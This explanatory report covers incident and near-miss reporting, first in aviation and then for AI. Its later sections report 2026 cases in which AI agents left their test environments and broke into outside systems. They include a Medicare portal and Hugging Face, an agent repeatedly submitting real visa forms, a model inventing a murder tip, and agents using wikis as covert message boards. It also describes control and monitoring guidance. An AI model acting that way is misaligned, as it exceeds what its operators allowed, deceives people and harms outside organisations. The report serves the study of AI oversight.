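Suppose an airline finds that its crews often misread a particular approach chart. If it tells the safety team, a journalist can't get the airline's submission through a freedom of information request. The FAA can still warn other airlines about the chart without naming the airline that reported it. In its *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025), the FAA argued that without this protection, companies would be reluctant to share hazards they had not yet confirmed.

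The FAA has long used this kind of protection. Its *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Information* (2003) covers recorded flight data, and its *Amended Designation of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Information* (2023) covers pilots' reports to their airlines. Both were in force before the Washington collision. The new order may bring in more information, but the FAA already had more evidence than it used before the collision, and a shortage of information from airlines was not its main problem.

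If a company tells the safety team that it has not adopted a recommended improvement, secrecy may also keep outsiders from finding out until an accident happens. The FAA has a reason to offer that secrecy, because companies might not admit their inaction without it. But somebody other than the FAA and the companies should be able to check whether they act on safety proposals, especially as the FAA left one from its own controllers unanswered for years.

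The order need not conflict with the public database that the NTSB wants, because the order protects information that others submit voluntarily and the database could draw on the FAA's own radar records. A resident, a helicopter operator or a member of Congress could then see, without reading any pilot's report, how many aircraft had passed within 500 feet of each other near an airport.

### Why a near miss can look like a success

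Psychology may help explain why so many people accepted the close encounters. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. The manager made the same decisions in each version, but participants judged the lucky manager much more like the successful one than like the one who failed. People who had learned about earlier near misses were also more willing to take a risk than people who hadn't.

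These were imaginary missions, and an air traffic organisation has data and procedures that the participants lacked. But the NTSB's account of the Washington tower fits the same pattern. Controllers relied on pilots to avoid each other by eye because it had worked many times before, and each safe landing made the arrangement seem more reliable. The controllers also described a habit of "just make it work" when traffic was heavy.

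A short calculation shows why that confidence was unjustified. Suppose each encounter within 500 feet has a 1 in 200 chance of ending in a collision, independently of the others. With 67 encounters a year, a collision would happen about once every three years on average. Yet the chance of getting through 348 encounters without one would be:

(199 ÷ 200)³⁴⁸ ≈ 0.17, or 17 percent

The risk per encounter is unknown, and some encounters were much more dangerous than others. But several years without a collision could not show that the route was safe, even though anyone working there would have seen them as hundreds of successes.

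False alarms make the problem worse. Homendy cites a study of 607 conflict alerts at 22 air traffic facilities. These alarms warn controllers when two aircraft may collide. Between 81 and 87 percent were nuisance alerts, and near airports, controllers did not respond to 44 percent of all alerts. None of the ignored alerts in the study led to a recorded error. In the half hour before the Washington collision, a conflict alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions. It sounded the same whether the danger was slight or serious.

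However, people don't always see a near miss as a success. The tower's working group treated the 2013 near miss as a reason to move the helicopter route. The managers who rejected its proposals had not been in the tower that day, and they would have had to redraw a chart and find another way for helicopters to cross the city. A near miss may be more persuasive to those who saw it than to those who would have to make the changes.

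### Why nobody knows how many accidents ASRS prevents

ASRS began across the whole country in 1976, so researchers can't compare accident rates at airports with and without it. They can compare rates before and after it began, but collision-avoidance equipment, training and air traffic control all changed over the same decades. Some of those changes may have resulted partly from ASRS reports, which makes it even harder to say how much ASRS contributed to safety.

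Airline accidents are also too rare to show an effect clearly. Suppose a country would average four fatal airline accidents every 20 years, and a reporting system halves the risk, lowering the average to two. Without the system, the country would still have a 24 percent chance of seeing two or fewer accidents in 20 years. Even after 20 years, researchers might be unable to tell whether a low count was due to the system or to luck.

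Comparing airlines that joined ASIAS at different times may not isolate its effect, because they chose to join, and an airline that volunteers its data probably takes more care in other ways. The effects of different programmes are also hard to separate, because airlines forward most of the reports that ASRS now receives. A hazard that somebody fixes after an ASRS alert might have come to light through ASAP as well.

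The railway trials had some of the comparisons that aviation lacks. Their best results make it plausible that reporting can prevent accidents when people act on the reports, but they don't show how many crashes ASRS has prevented. The Washington collision doesn't settle the question either, because one accident is little evidence of how many others a reporting system may have prevented, and we can't count accidents that didn't happen.

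Researchers could learn more by measuring hazards instead of accidents. For example, when the helicopter operator near Washington changed its procedures, the FAA could have counted how often the operator's helicopters set off airliners' alarms in the year before and the year after. It could then have compared the change with the change for other operators on the same routes. These encounters are common enough to show a difference within months, and radar would record them even if no pilot filed a report.

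## AI incident databases and the first proposals for confidential reporting, from 2018

Radar records close encounters between aircraft whether or not anyone reports them, but the public has no comparable record of near misses involving AI. People learn about AI failures mostly from the news, which is also the main source for the AI Incident Database, the best-known collection of such failures.

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database in late 2018 with aviation as a model. McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that aviation and nuclear power studied their failures systematically, while AI companies kept repeating mistakes because they had no shared record of them. McGregor expected companies and governments to collect and share incidents too. Eight years later they mostly have not, and volunteers and researchers still do much of the work.

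### How an entry is made

Anyone can submit a news story through a form on the database's website. Editors review it, group it with other stories about the same event, and record who allegedly developed the AI system, who deployed it and who suffered harm. The editors accept any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving AI, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025).

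In September 2026, for example, the front page of the AI Incident Database showed the case of an Australian woman who agreed to let AI software transcribe her first appointment with a urologist. The software reportedly added a false claim to her medical record that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The entry is based on a story from an Australian broadcaster.

The database held 962 incidents in March 2025 and 1,597 on July 27, 2026. This growth doesn't show how fast AI harms are increasing, because editors also add old cases. An entry added in September 2026, for example, concerns a Kansas police lieutenant arrested in 2022 for using a licence-plate reader system to follow his wife. The total also depends on a handful of people, mainly current or former editors, who have submitted hundreds of stories, while most contributors have submitted only one. One of the handful told Richards and colleagues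 that the search for more stories about an incident ended when new articles added nothing or time ran out.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, launched a more automated monitor in 2023. Its software searches the news and groups articles about the same event. By early December 2026, the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as McGregor's database.

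The two totals aren't comparable because the monitor also counts hazards that have not yet harmed anyone. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened the monitor's entries in September for actual harm in which AI had played a part, and merged duplicates. This left 6,129 incidents that appeared only in the monitor and 2,872 from McGregor's database and a similar collection called AIAAIC.

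### Why the databases miss near misses

If the urologist had read the transcript, noticed the mushrooms and deleted the line, the software would have made the same mistake, but the patient would have had nothing to complain about and the broadcaster no story. The database's rules would allow an entry about this near miss, but the entry would need an article, and nobody would have written one.

In practice the editors concentrate on harm. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe AI incidents as "harm events to individuals and society" in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*.

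News coverage also affects which harms the database includes. Richards and colleagues point out that journalists prefer surprising or controversial events, that only a small fraction of the incidents they cover reach the database, and that nearly all the stories are in English. The database may therefore miss a dull error that affects thousands of people but include a celebrity deepfake within days.

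Engineers may learn little even from a well-covered incident. A news story about the urologist's patient can show that the record was wrong, but probably not whether the software misheard a word or invented the whole sentence. The difference matters because a fix for one problem might not fix the other.

One exception is the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Carl Macrae, the critic of hospital reporting, could identify 24 sources of risk behind it because official investigators had published detailed findings. AI has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate a false medical note or a chatbot's bad advice, so better databases alone would not supply the missing explanations.

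### Who responds after an AI harm

The database's editors sought explanations from companies by inviting developers and deployers to submit responses. In 2023 they began tagging any responses they found, and by March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents.

Richards and colleagues read these and found that 97 percent did not meet the editors' own definition of a response. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. Microsoft, for instance, published a blog post after its chatbot Tay sent racist messages, and a robot company released a report after one of its security robots hit a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies said they wanted to learn and improve, but did not say what they had learned or what they would do differently.

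Many of the other tagged reports were quoted replies to questions from journalists or regulators, and these often blamed somebody else. For example, after reporters accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing AI-written articles under invented names, its publisher said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them.

One might expect more responses when it is obvious who was responsible, but Richards and colleagues found the opposite:

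| Who was behind the AI system | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with tagged responses |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation both developed and deployed it | 45% | 33% |
| Nobody knows who developed or deployed it | 9% | 29% |

Most incidents in the second row involve deepfakes, and the people who responded were not the culprits. When fake nude images of girls circulated at a New Jersey high school, the database recorded 21 responses. Parents organised meetings, the school promised to teach students about AI misuse, and the police opened an investigation. People may have responded so actively because they were angry at having nobody to hold responsible. But 48 incidents is a small sample, and the table partly reflects what the editors chose to tag.

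*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, also found that AI developers and users report too little. For now, researchers can learn more from the databases about how society reacts to AI failures than about how to prevent them.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about important risks and events in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether these filings mention incidents in McGregor's database. They linked 307 incidents between 2019 and 2026 to 21 companies. Alphabet accounted for 86 of them, Meta for 81, Tesla for 36 and Microsoft for 35. For each incident, they then searched the company's annual, quarterly and special reports from the following 12 months.

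| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description that identified the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. In only 84 of the 278 cases, it mentioned both the kind of technology and the kind of harm involved. For example, a company might warn that chatbots can make mistakes but not that they can harm children.

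Two of the four identified incidents had cost the companies involved a great deal of money. Zillow lost about $304 million when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported a $478 million charge for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car unit. None of the 57 errors by generative AI or the 70 cases of misinformation and harmful content appeared in a way that investors could recognise.

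The search seems reliable. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the supposedly undisclosed incidents and found nothing they had missed. A second coder disagreed with them about all three cases in the table's second row, so the figure of four is more reliable than the combined total of seven.

These results don't show that any company broke the law. Companies must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's error may cost Alphabet nothing. Some companies may have discussed an incident in a blog post or press release, which the researchers did not search. SEC filings were not designed to be incident reports, so a rate of 1.3 percent is not the sign of a serious problem with candour that it would be if a factory's staff reported so few of the events its sensors detected.

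Allmendinger and colleagues used a larger sample and checked only whether the company had warned investors about that type of risk. They found 1,901 incidents with readable filings from both before and after the event. In half of these, the company mentioned the type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. AI models did most of the classification, and people who checked samples largely agreed with the results.

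In November 2024, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to the company's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk behind the first incident but not the second. Across the sample, companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that filings record risks to the company rather than to the public.

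Requiring disclosure to investors can change behaviour. Research shows that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But mine operators already have to record injuries, while companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the AI incidents in the sample.

### Proposals to copy aviation

Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued in 2023 that collecting press reports does not prevent incidents. Learning how people stopped one serious incident could help prevent the next, and the people who build and use AI systems have that knowledge. Shrishak therefore proposed encouraging them to share near misses through a voluntary, confidential system like aviation's, in which reporting does not lead to punishment. In the example of the false medical note, the urologist or the software company could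 report the deleted line, and other companies could test their software for the same fault.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a more detailed plan in June 2024. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked Congress to create a national hub for reports about AI, modelled partly on ASRS. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards but does not enforce them, would probably run the hub, much as NASA runs ASRS.

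Companies, researchers and members of the public could all send in reports, including about dangers that had not yet harmed anyone, such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons. The form would require as little information as possible. People filing reports could reveal their names to the hub's staff alone. Companies that let the hub share a redacted version of their report with other contributors would get fuller or faster access to everyone else's reports.

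The plan protects reporters less than ASRS does. The hub could pass reports to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, both of which can take companies to court. Croxton and colleagues say only that the hub should take steps to minimise retribution against organisations that report voluntarily. They also propose legal protection for employees whose employers retaliate, which matters because an AI engineer, like a train driver, has more to fear from an employer than from a regulator.

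They estimated the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year, several times what NASA pays its contractor to process ASRS reports. Almost two years later, NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents, where McGregor presented *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). As of June 2026, McGregor had still found no government system able to collect and share incident data on a large scale.

Others doubted that voluntary reporting would be enough. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends requiring companies to report certain incidents to an independent body. But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, told Bloomberg Government in *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that sweeping requirements would burden companies and collect unnecessary information.

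### MITRE's sharing scheme

MITRE, the non-profit that pools airlines' safety data in ASIAS, built a confidential reporting system without waiting for Congress. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) described the project on September 30, and MITRE (2024) announced the launch of AI Incident Sharing two days later.

Anyone can report an attack or accident involving an AI system through a public website. MITRE then considers the reporter's organisation for membership of a trusted group that receives anonymised data about other incidents. For example, a bank that reports how a customer tricked its chatbot into revealing account details may learn which tricks have worked on other banks. The bank would be reporting to get information, unlike pilots, who report to ASRS partly to avoid a penalty.

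This reward suits organisations that defend AI systems against attackers, since each wants to know what the others have seen. It offers less to a developer whose own product has failed. The membership fits this explanation. MITRE named 16 organisations that had worked on the wider project, including Microsoft, Intel, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Verizon Business, the security firm CrowdStrike, and Booz Allen Hamilton, whose employees read the ASRS reports. Apart from Microsoft, few of the 16 are known for developing large AI models, and the list did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

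It is hard to tell how much the members share. Sundar (2025) promised faster incident sharing that year in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* but did not give the number of reports received. Cunningham and Dotter (May 2026) reported in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* on the growth of ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of ways to attack and defend AI systems. A larger catalogue is useful to security teams, but it doesn't show whether companies are reporting their own failures in confidence.

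### Seven choices and nine industries

Wei and Heim wanted to help governments choose among these designs. They reviewed research on AI and on nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and health care. From this they reduced the design of a reporting system to seven choices, which the table applies to ASRS and the AI Incident Database.

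| Choice | Options | ASRS | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders or governments | Aviation workers, to NASA | Anyone, to a non-profit |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Mostly safety and rights |
| How far the danger has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Mostly harm |
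| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, then anonymous | Matters little, since the evidence is already public |
| What happens next | Information sharing, public disclosure, audits or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database | A public database |

McGregor's database has the same goal as ASRS and is also voluntary, but its reports come from people who read about an incident, not from people who were there. Wei and Heim found official or industry systems as well as independent databases in eight of the nine industries. But they chose industries with well-established reporting, so their comparison can't prove that these systems made the industries safer. They also did not compare the costs of reporting with its benefits.

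Wei and Heim conclude that governments and industry bodies should consider accepting near-miss reports from employees, users, outside experts and the public. These reports could go to a separate system or to the one that handles reports of harm. Near-miss reporting systems are usually voluntary, and Wei and Heim found wide agreement that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. Their argument depends on the ratio of near misses to harmful incidents being about the same in AI as in fields such as health care.

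A reporting system would also need a clear definition of a near miss. If every correction to an AI transcript counted, reports of misspelt names would make the false drug claims hard to find. Each report would have to contain enough detail to explain the error, including what the user and the AI system each did. For the medical note, this could mean the recording, the first draft and the doctor's correction, all of which contain private information about the patient.

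Reports may also go to the wrong company and get no further. Wei and Heim cite a European survey in which 81 percent of consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and 10 percent told the government. A urologist would probably complain to the company that sold the transcription software. If that software was built on another firm's model, that firm might never hear about the problem, even though its other customers have it too. Pesticides raise a similar difficulty because farm workers, doctors and poison centres each see different harms. American agencies collect reports from all of them.

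Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join a voluntary system as readily as aviation did. Developers compete fiercely and keep secret the technical details that others would need in order to learn from a failure, and the industry has almost no unions to help run such a system.

### The founder's advice in 2026

McGregor thinks companies don't share incidents mainly because they fear lawsuits. A person suing for damages has to show harm, and a company's honest account of what its product did wrong could be excellent evidence. The fear has grown since March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar cases pending. Doctors have the same worry. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not demand the reports.

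In June 2026 McGregor therefore advised companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. For example, the maker of the transcription software might receive a dozen complaints that it had invented drug use. Its lawyers could then tell the engineers that the software must link every statement about drugs to the words in the recording. The engineers would have what they need to fix the problem, without a detailed account of each patient's distress that opposing lawyers could find. McGregor acknowledges that this takes careful design and is working on it with another organisation, Arcadia Impact.

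The advice could make one company's product safer, but other makers of transcription software would learn nothing from it. United Airlines similarly warned only its own pilots about the approach to Dulles. The arrangement could also make it harder for an injured patient to prove what the company knew. It is a reasonable response to current law, but a poor substitute for the shared record that McGregor set out to build.

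McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, in which someone attacks or manipulates an AI system, and to label the data clearly as such. Governments already have decades of experience sharing information about software vulnerabilities, and companies rarely object. Collecting evidence that could make powerful companies liable for harm is politically much harder. The EU and California require reports of only the most serious incidents. A bill introduced in Congress that month, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of AI incident and begin with voluntary measures.

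McGregor wants governments to broaden the scope once they have the staff and experience. Until then, a hospital could tell the government about a hacker who had altered its transcription software, but not about a false note the software had produced on its own.

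## AI agent incidents and the duty to report them, 2025–2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. AI agents are systems that work through many-step tasks on their own by searching the web, running programs or filling in forms. In most of these cases, developers were testing or training the agents. The affected organisations often did not know about the break-ins, so any response depended largely on how soon the developer noticed and whom it told.

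### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

In July, AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Hugging Face announced the hack, and *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it five days later.

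On August 3, the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products". OpenAI later published a technical report and let outsiders investigate (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

The break-in also led OpenAI to search the records of its billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, where it found an agent that had been researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents released in the Australian parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found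 no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

Sources differ on how long OpenAI took. Fischer and Presta write that it waited a month, while the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government heard almost three months after the event. Both are right, because the month starts when OpenAI discovered the breach and the three months start when it happened:

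June 19 to August 12 = 54 days before OpenAI had documented the breach

August 12 to September 10 = 29 days before it told Services Australia

That makes 83 days. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives 84 because it counts from the American date of the breach, June 18, to the Australian date of the email.

Services Australia then lost more time. Its staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on September 15 but did not ask OpenAI for details until September 22, according to Bot Mutiny. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI had chosen a poor address for such serious news, but the agency also had no quick way to pass a warning from that inbox to the people who needed it.

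In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its own response. It had waited to report because it wanted to investigate first and give the government a full account, but it now accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings. NERC largely avoids this choice between speed and completeness by requiring a short notice first and leaving the causes for later.

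OpenAI also judged that its agent's activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its own threshold for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access", Smalley and Greig report. But the tabled documents describe a failed attempt to reach data that was not public, which would make it a near miss. The agent succeeded at its next target. A company that discloses only successful break-ins leaves out near misses like this one.

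### Who told the public

Outsiders were the first to reveal several of the year's incidents. Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into, and Albanese announced the break-in at the Medicare portal. Reuters found that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had been using wikis as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public nearly two months later, and only because *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

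OpenAI made its statement about the wikis on September 5. It also promised to share a framework for reporting break-ins by escaped agents, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). By then OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for more than three weeks, and Services Australia had still not heard of it.

In early October, OpenAI reported that its agents had got into another Australian government agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). OpenAI's disclosures can't show whether agents were misbehaving more often, because the company was also searching harder.

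### What Anthropic found in its transcripts

Anthropic also found some of its incidents months late, although it published them itself. On July 30 it described three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had searched about 141,000 cybersecurity test transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

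The search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth break-in, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

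Transcripts give AI developers an advantage over airlines and hospitals, where a near miss may exist only in somebody's memory. But the Texas City refinery also had records of its dangerous startups, and nobody looked at them. Anthropic reviewed its transcripts but missed a case until it prepared them for outsiders. Using Claude to review Claude was probably the only practical way to get through 9.2 million transcripts, though a model could overlook conduct it doesn't recognise as wrong.

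A month later Anthropic published some milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In one, described in Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application form. When the copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It did this 20 times, once in May and 19 times in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The applications were incomplete, and the department had not processed any of them.

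The first application, in May, did no harm and took up one line in a government database, but it had the same cause as the other 19. If someone had noticed it and fixed the test, Anthropic might have prevented the rest.

In another case, Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page with a tip form for an unsolved murder. The model submitted a tip that said, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it.

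Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The company is changing its training to make this less likely. It has also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. OpenAI has cut its research environments off from the live internet and gives agents stored copies of web pages instead. Removing the connection is a stronger fix than changing the training, because it works even if the agent is still persistent. But some tests will eventually need live access, since customers use these agents on the live internet.

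Anthropic's report did not name the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also gave less detail than usual for the same reason. NASA's analysts similarly give up detail when they de-identify a pilot's report. In Anthropic's case, journalists named some of the organisations within days.

### How long each step took

The table sets out the dates for the incidents that the developers found in their own records. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

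| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's fourth break-in | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | Late September |
| Visa applications | May and August | By October 9 | By October 9 | October 9 |
| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

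The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times. Anthropic learned of the tip after 72 days and told the police 9 days later. In the Medicare case, too, more time probably passed before the discovery than after it. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months.

Developers therefore need to find and report incidents faster. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare break-in and alerted staff to review it urgently. That would have removed most of the delay, but only if the staff had then told Services Australia.

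### What the laws require

Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires an American company to report a break-in by its own agent. Three states and the European Union have laws for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Yes |
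| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay, to the EU's AI Office | Yes |

No break-in so far has clearly met the states' definition, which Fischer and Presta call narrow. California's 24-hour rule suggests that its legislators had threats to life in mind. An agent that copies files from a statistics server poses no such threat, and most of the reported break-ins did not expose personal data. New York and Illinois adopted essentially the same definition, so their laws will shorten the deadline but won't cover many more events.

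A broader definition would have helped less than you might expect. Suppose these laws had covered both the Medicare breach and the false tip, each deadline had run from discovery, and the authorities had passed on the news the same day.

| | Discovered | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline | Actual notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | August 12 | August 15 | August 27 | September 10 |
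| False police tip | September 28 | October 1 | October 13 | October 7 |

Under California's deadline, Services Australia would have heard about the break-in two weeks sooner, but Anthropic would not have had to report any earlier. The 72-hour deadline would have sped up both reports, but Services Australia would still have heard 57 days after the break-in, and the police 75 days after the false tip.

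A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident may discourage companies from looking. OpenAI and Anthropic found most of these incidents because they chose to search old records. A developer that leaves its transcripts unread has nothing to report and looks safer than its competitors. Legislators could address this by also requiring developers to monitor their agents.

A report to a state government might not reach the people affected, either. A California official who learned of the Medicare breach would have had to find the right person in Canberra, which OpenAI failed to do.

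Criminal law offers little help to the organisations that the agents broke into. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and when an agent breaks in unprompted, it is hard to say who intended the access.

### Why Europe's rule is in dispute

The AI Act has already led OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But it isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the break-in.

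The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The agents that broke into Hugging Face arguably caused none of these. The European Commission includes cybersecurity breaches in its guidelines on serious incidents, which would cover the break-in, but the guidelines are not binding.

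OpenAI could therefore argue that it volunteered the information and is now under investigation for not providing more. The AI Office could answer that the Act requires companies to report serious incidents, that its guidelines explain what this means, and that a vague account defeats the purpose of reporting. Whoever is right, other companies will notice the outcome. If they conclude that it is safest to report nothing until the law clearly requires it, the AI Office will hear about fewer borderline cases.

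### The guidance from three American agencies

In mid-October, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which gives advice on handling these incidents. The NSA gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, while CISA helps others defend theirs. The agencies call advanced AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term. Their ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

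The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise rules, controls or security measures set by its operator. These rules can be explicit or implicit, and they define the limits of the task or keep humans in charge of it. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this, although the danger of a control incident was either imminent or "reasonably foreseeable". Near misses are usually defined by whether anyone came to harm, but this definition depends on whether the operator kept control. An event that harms no one can therefore be a full control incident, and a control near miss occurs earlier, while the operator still has control.

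The visa case shows where the boundaries lie. The table applies the definitions to what happened and to some invented variations.

| What happens in the test | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| The practice form doesn't load, and the agent stops and tells its operator | Neither, or at most a near miss |
| The agent finds the real form, but a filter prevents it from submitting | Control near miss |
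| The agent submits the real form, as Claude did | Control incident |
| An attacker hides text on a web page that tells the agent to submit the real form | Not a control incident, because an attacker directed it |
| An engineer tells the agent to submit the real form, thinking it is the practice copy | Not a control incident, because the operator directed it |

The 20 visa applications were near misses by the usual definition, since they seem to have harmed nobody. They were probably a control incident under the federal guidance, because the model left the practice environment its operator had assigned. Hoefer reaches the same conclusion.

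The first row is uncertain. Once one agent has gone looking for the real form, it is reasonably foreseeable that another will, so a practice form that doesn't load might count as a near miss even if the next agent behaves perfectly. A developer that read the definition this broadly would log every broken test page, while one that read it narrowly would log only cases where a filter had stopped something.

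The false police tip is harder to classify, but it probably counts, because the agencies' definition includes implicit rules and any sensible operator would expect the model not to invent evidence about a murder. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out filling in forms. One could therefore argue that the model was only carrying out an example task on a web page, as instructed. Companies can also easily deny that an implicit rule exists, then recognise it after an embarrassing event.

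The word "significant" is more open to dispute. The agencies advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, and say that severity scoring needs more work. Without a common scale, two companies could score the same event differently, and nobody could usefully compare their totals. NSA (2026), announcing the guidance, describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", but the guidance itself doesn't require such impacts. If an agent switched off its own monitoring inside a sealed test, that would meet the guidance's definition but perhaps not the announcement's.

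Some of the practices address problems that the 2026 cases exposed. Companies should limit agents' network access to a list of approved sites where possible, and give agents instructions that state what the task includes and excludes. They should give affected outsiders a way to report incidents to them. They should also expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses often.

After an incident, a company should preserve the evidence and work out what the agent did and why. Logs should resist tampering because a capable agent might be able to alter an ordinary log. The company should write an after-action report and strengthen its controls before it lets the agent resume. It should also coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information with the public.

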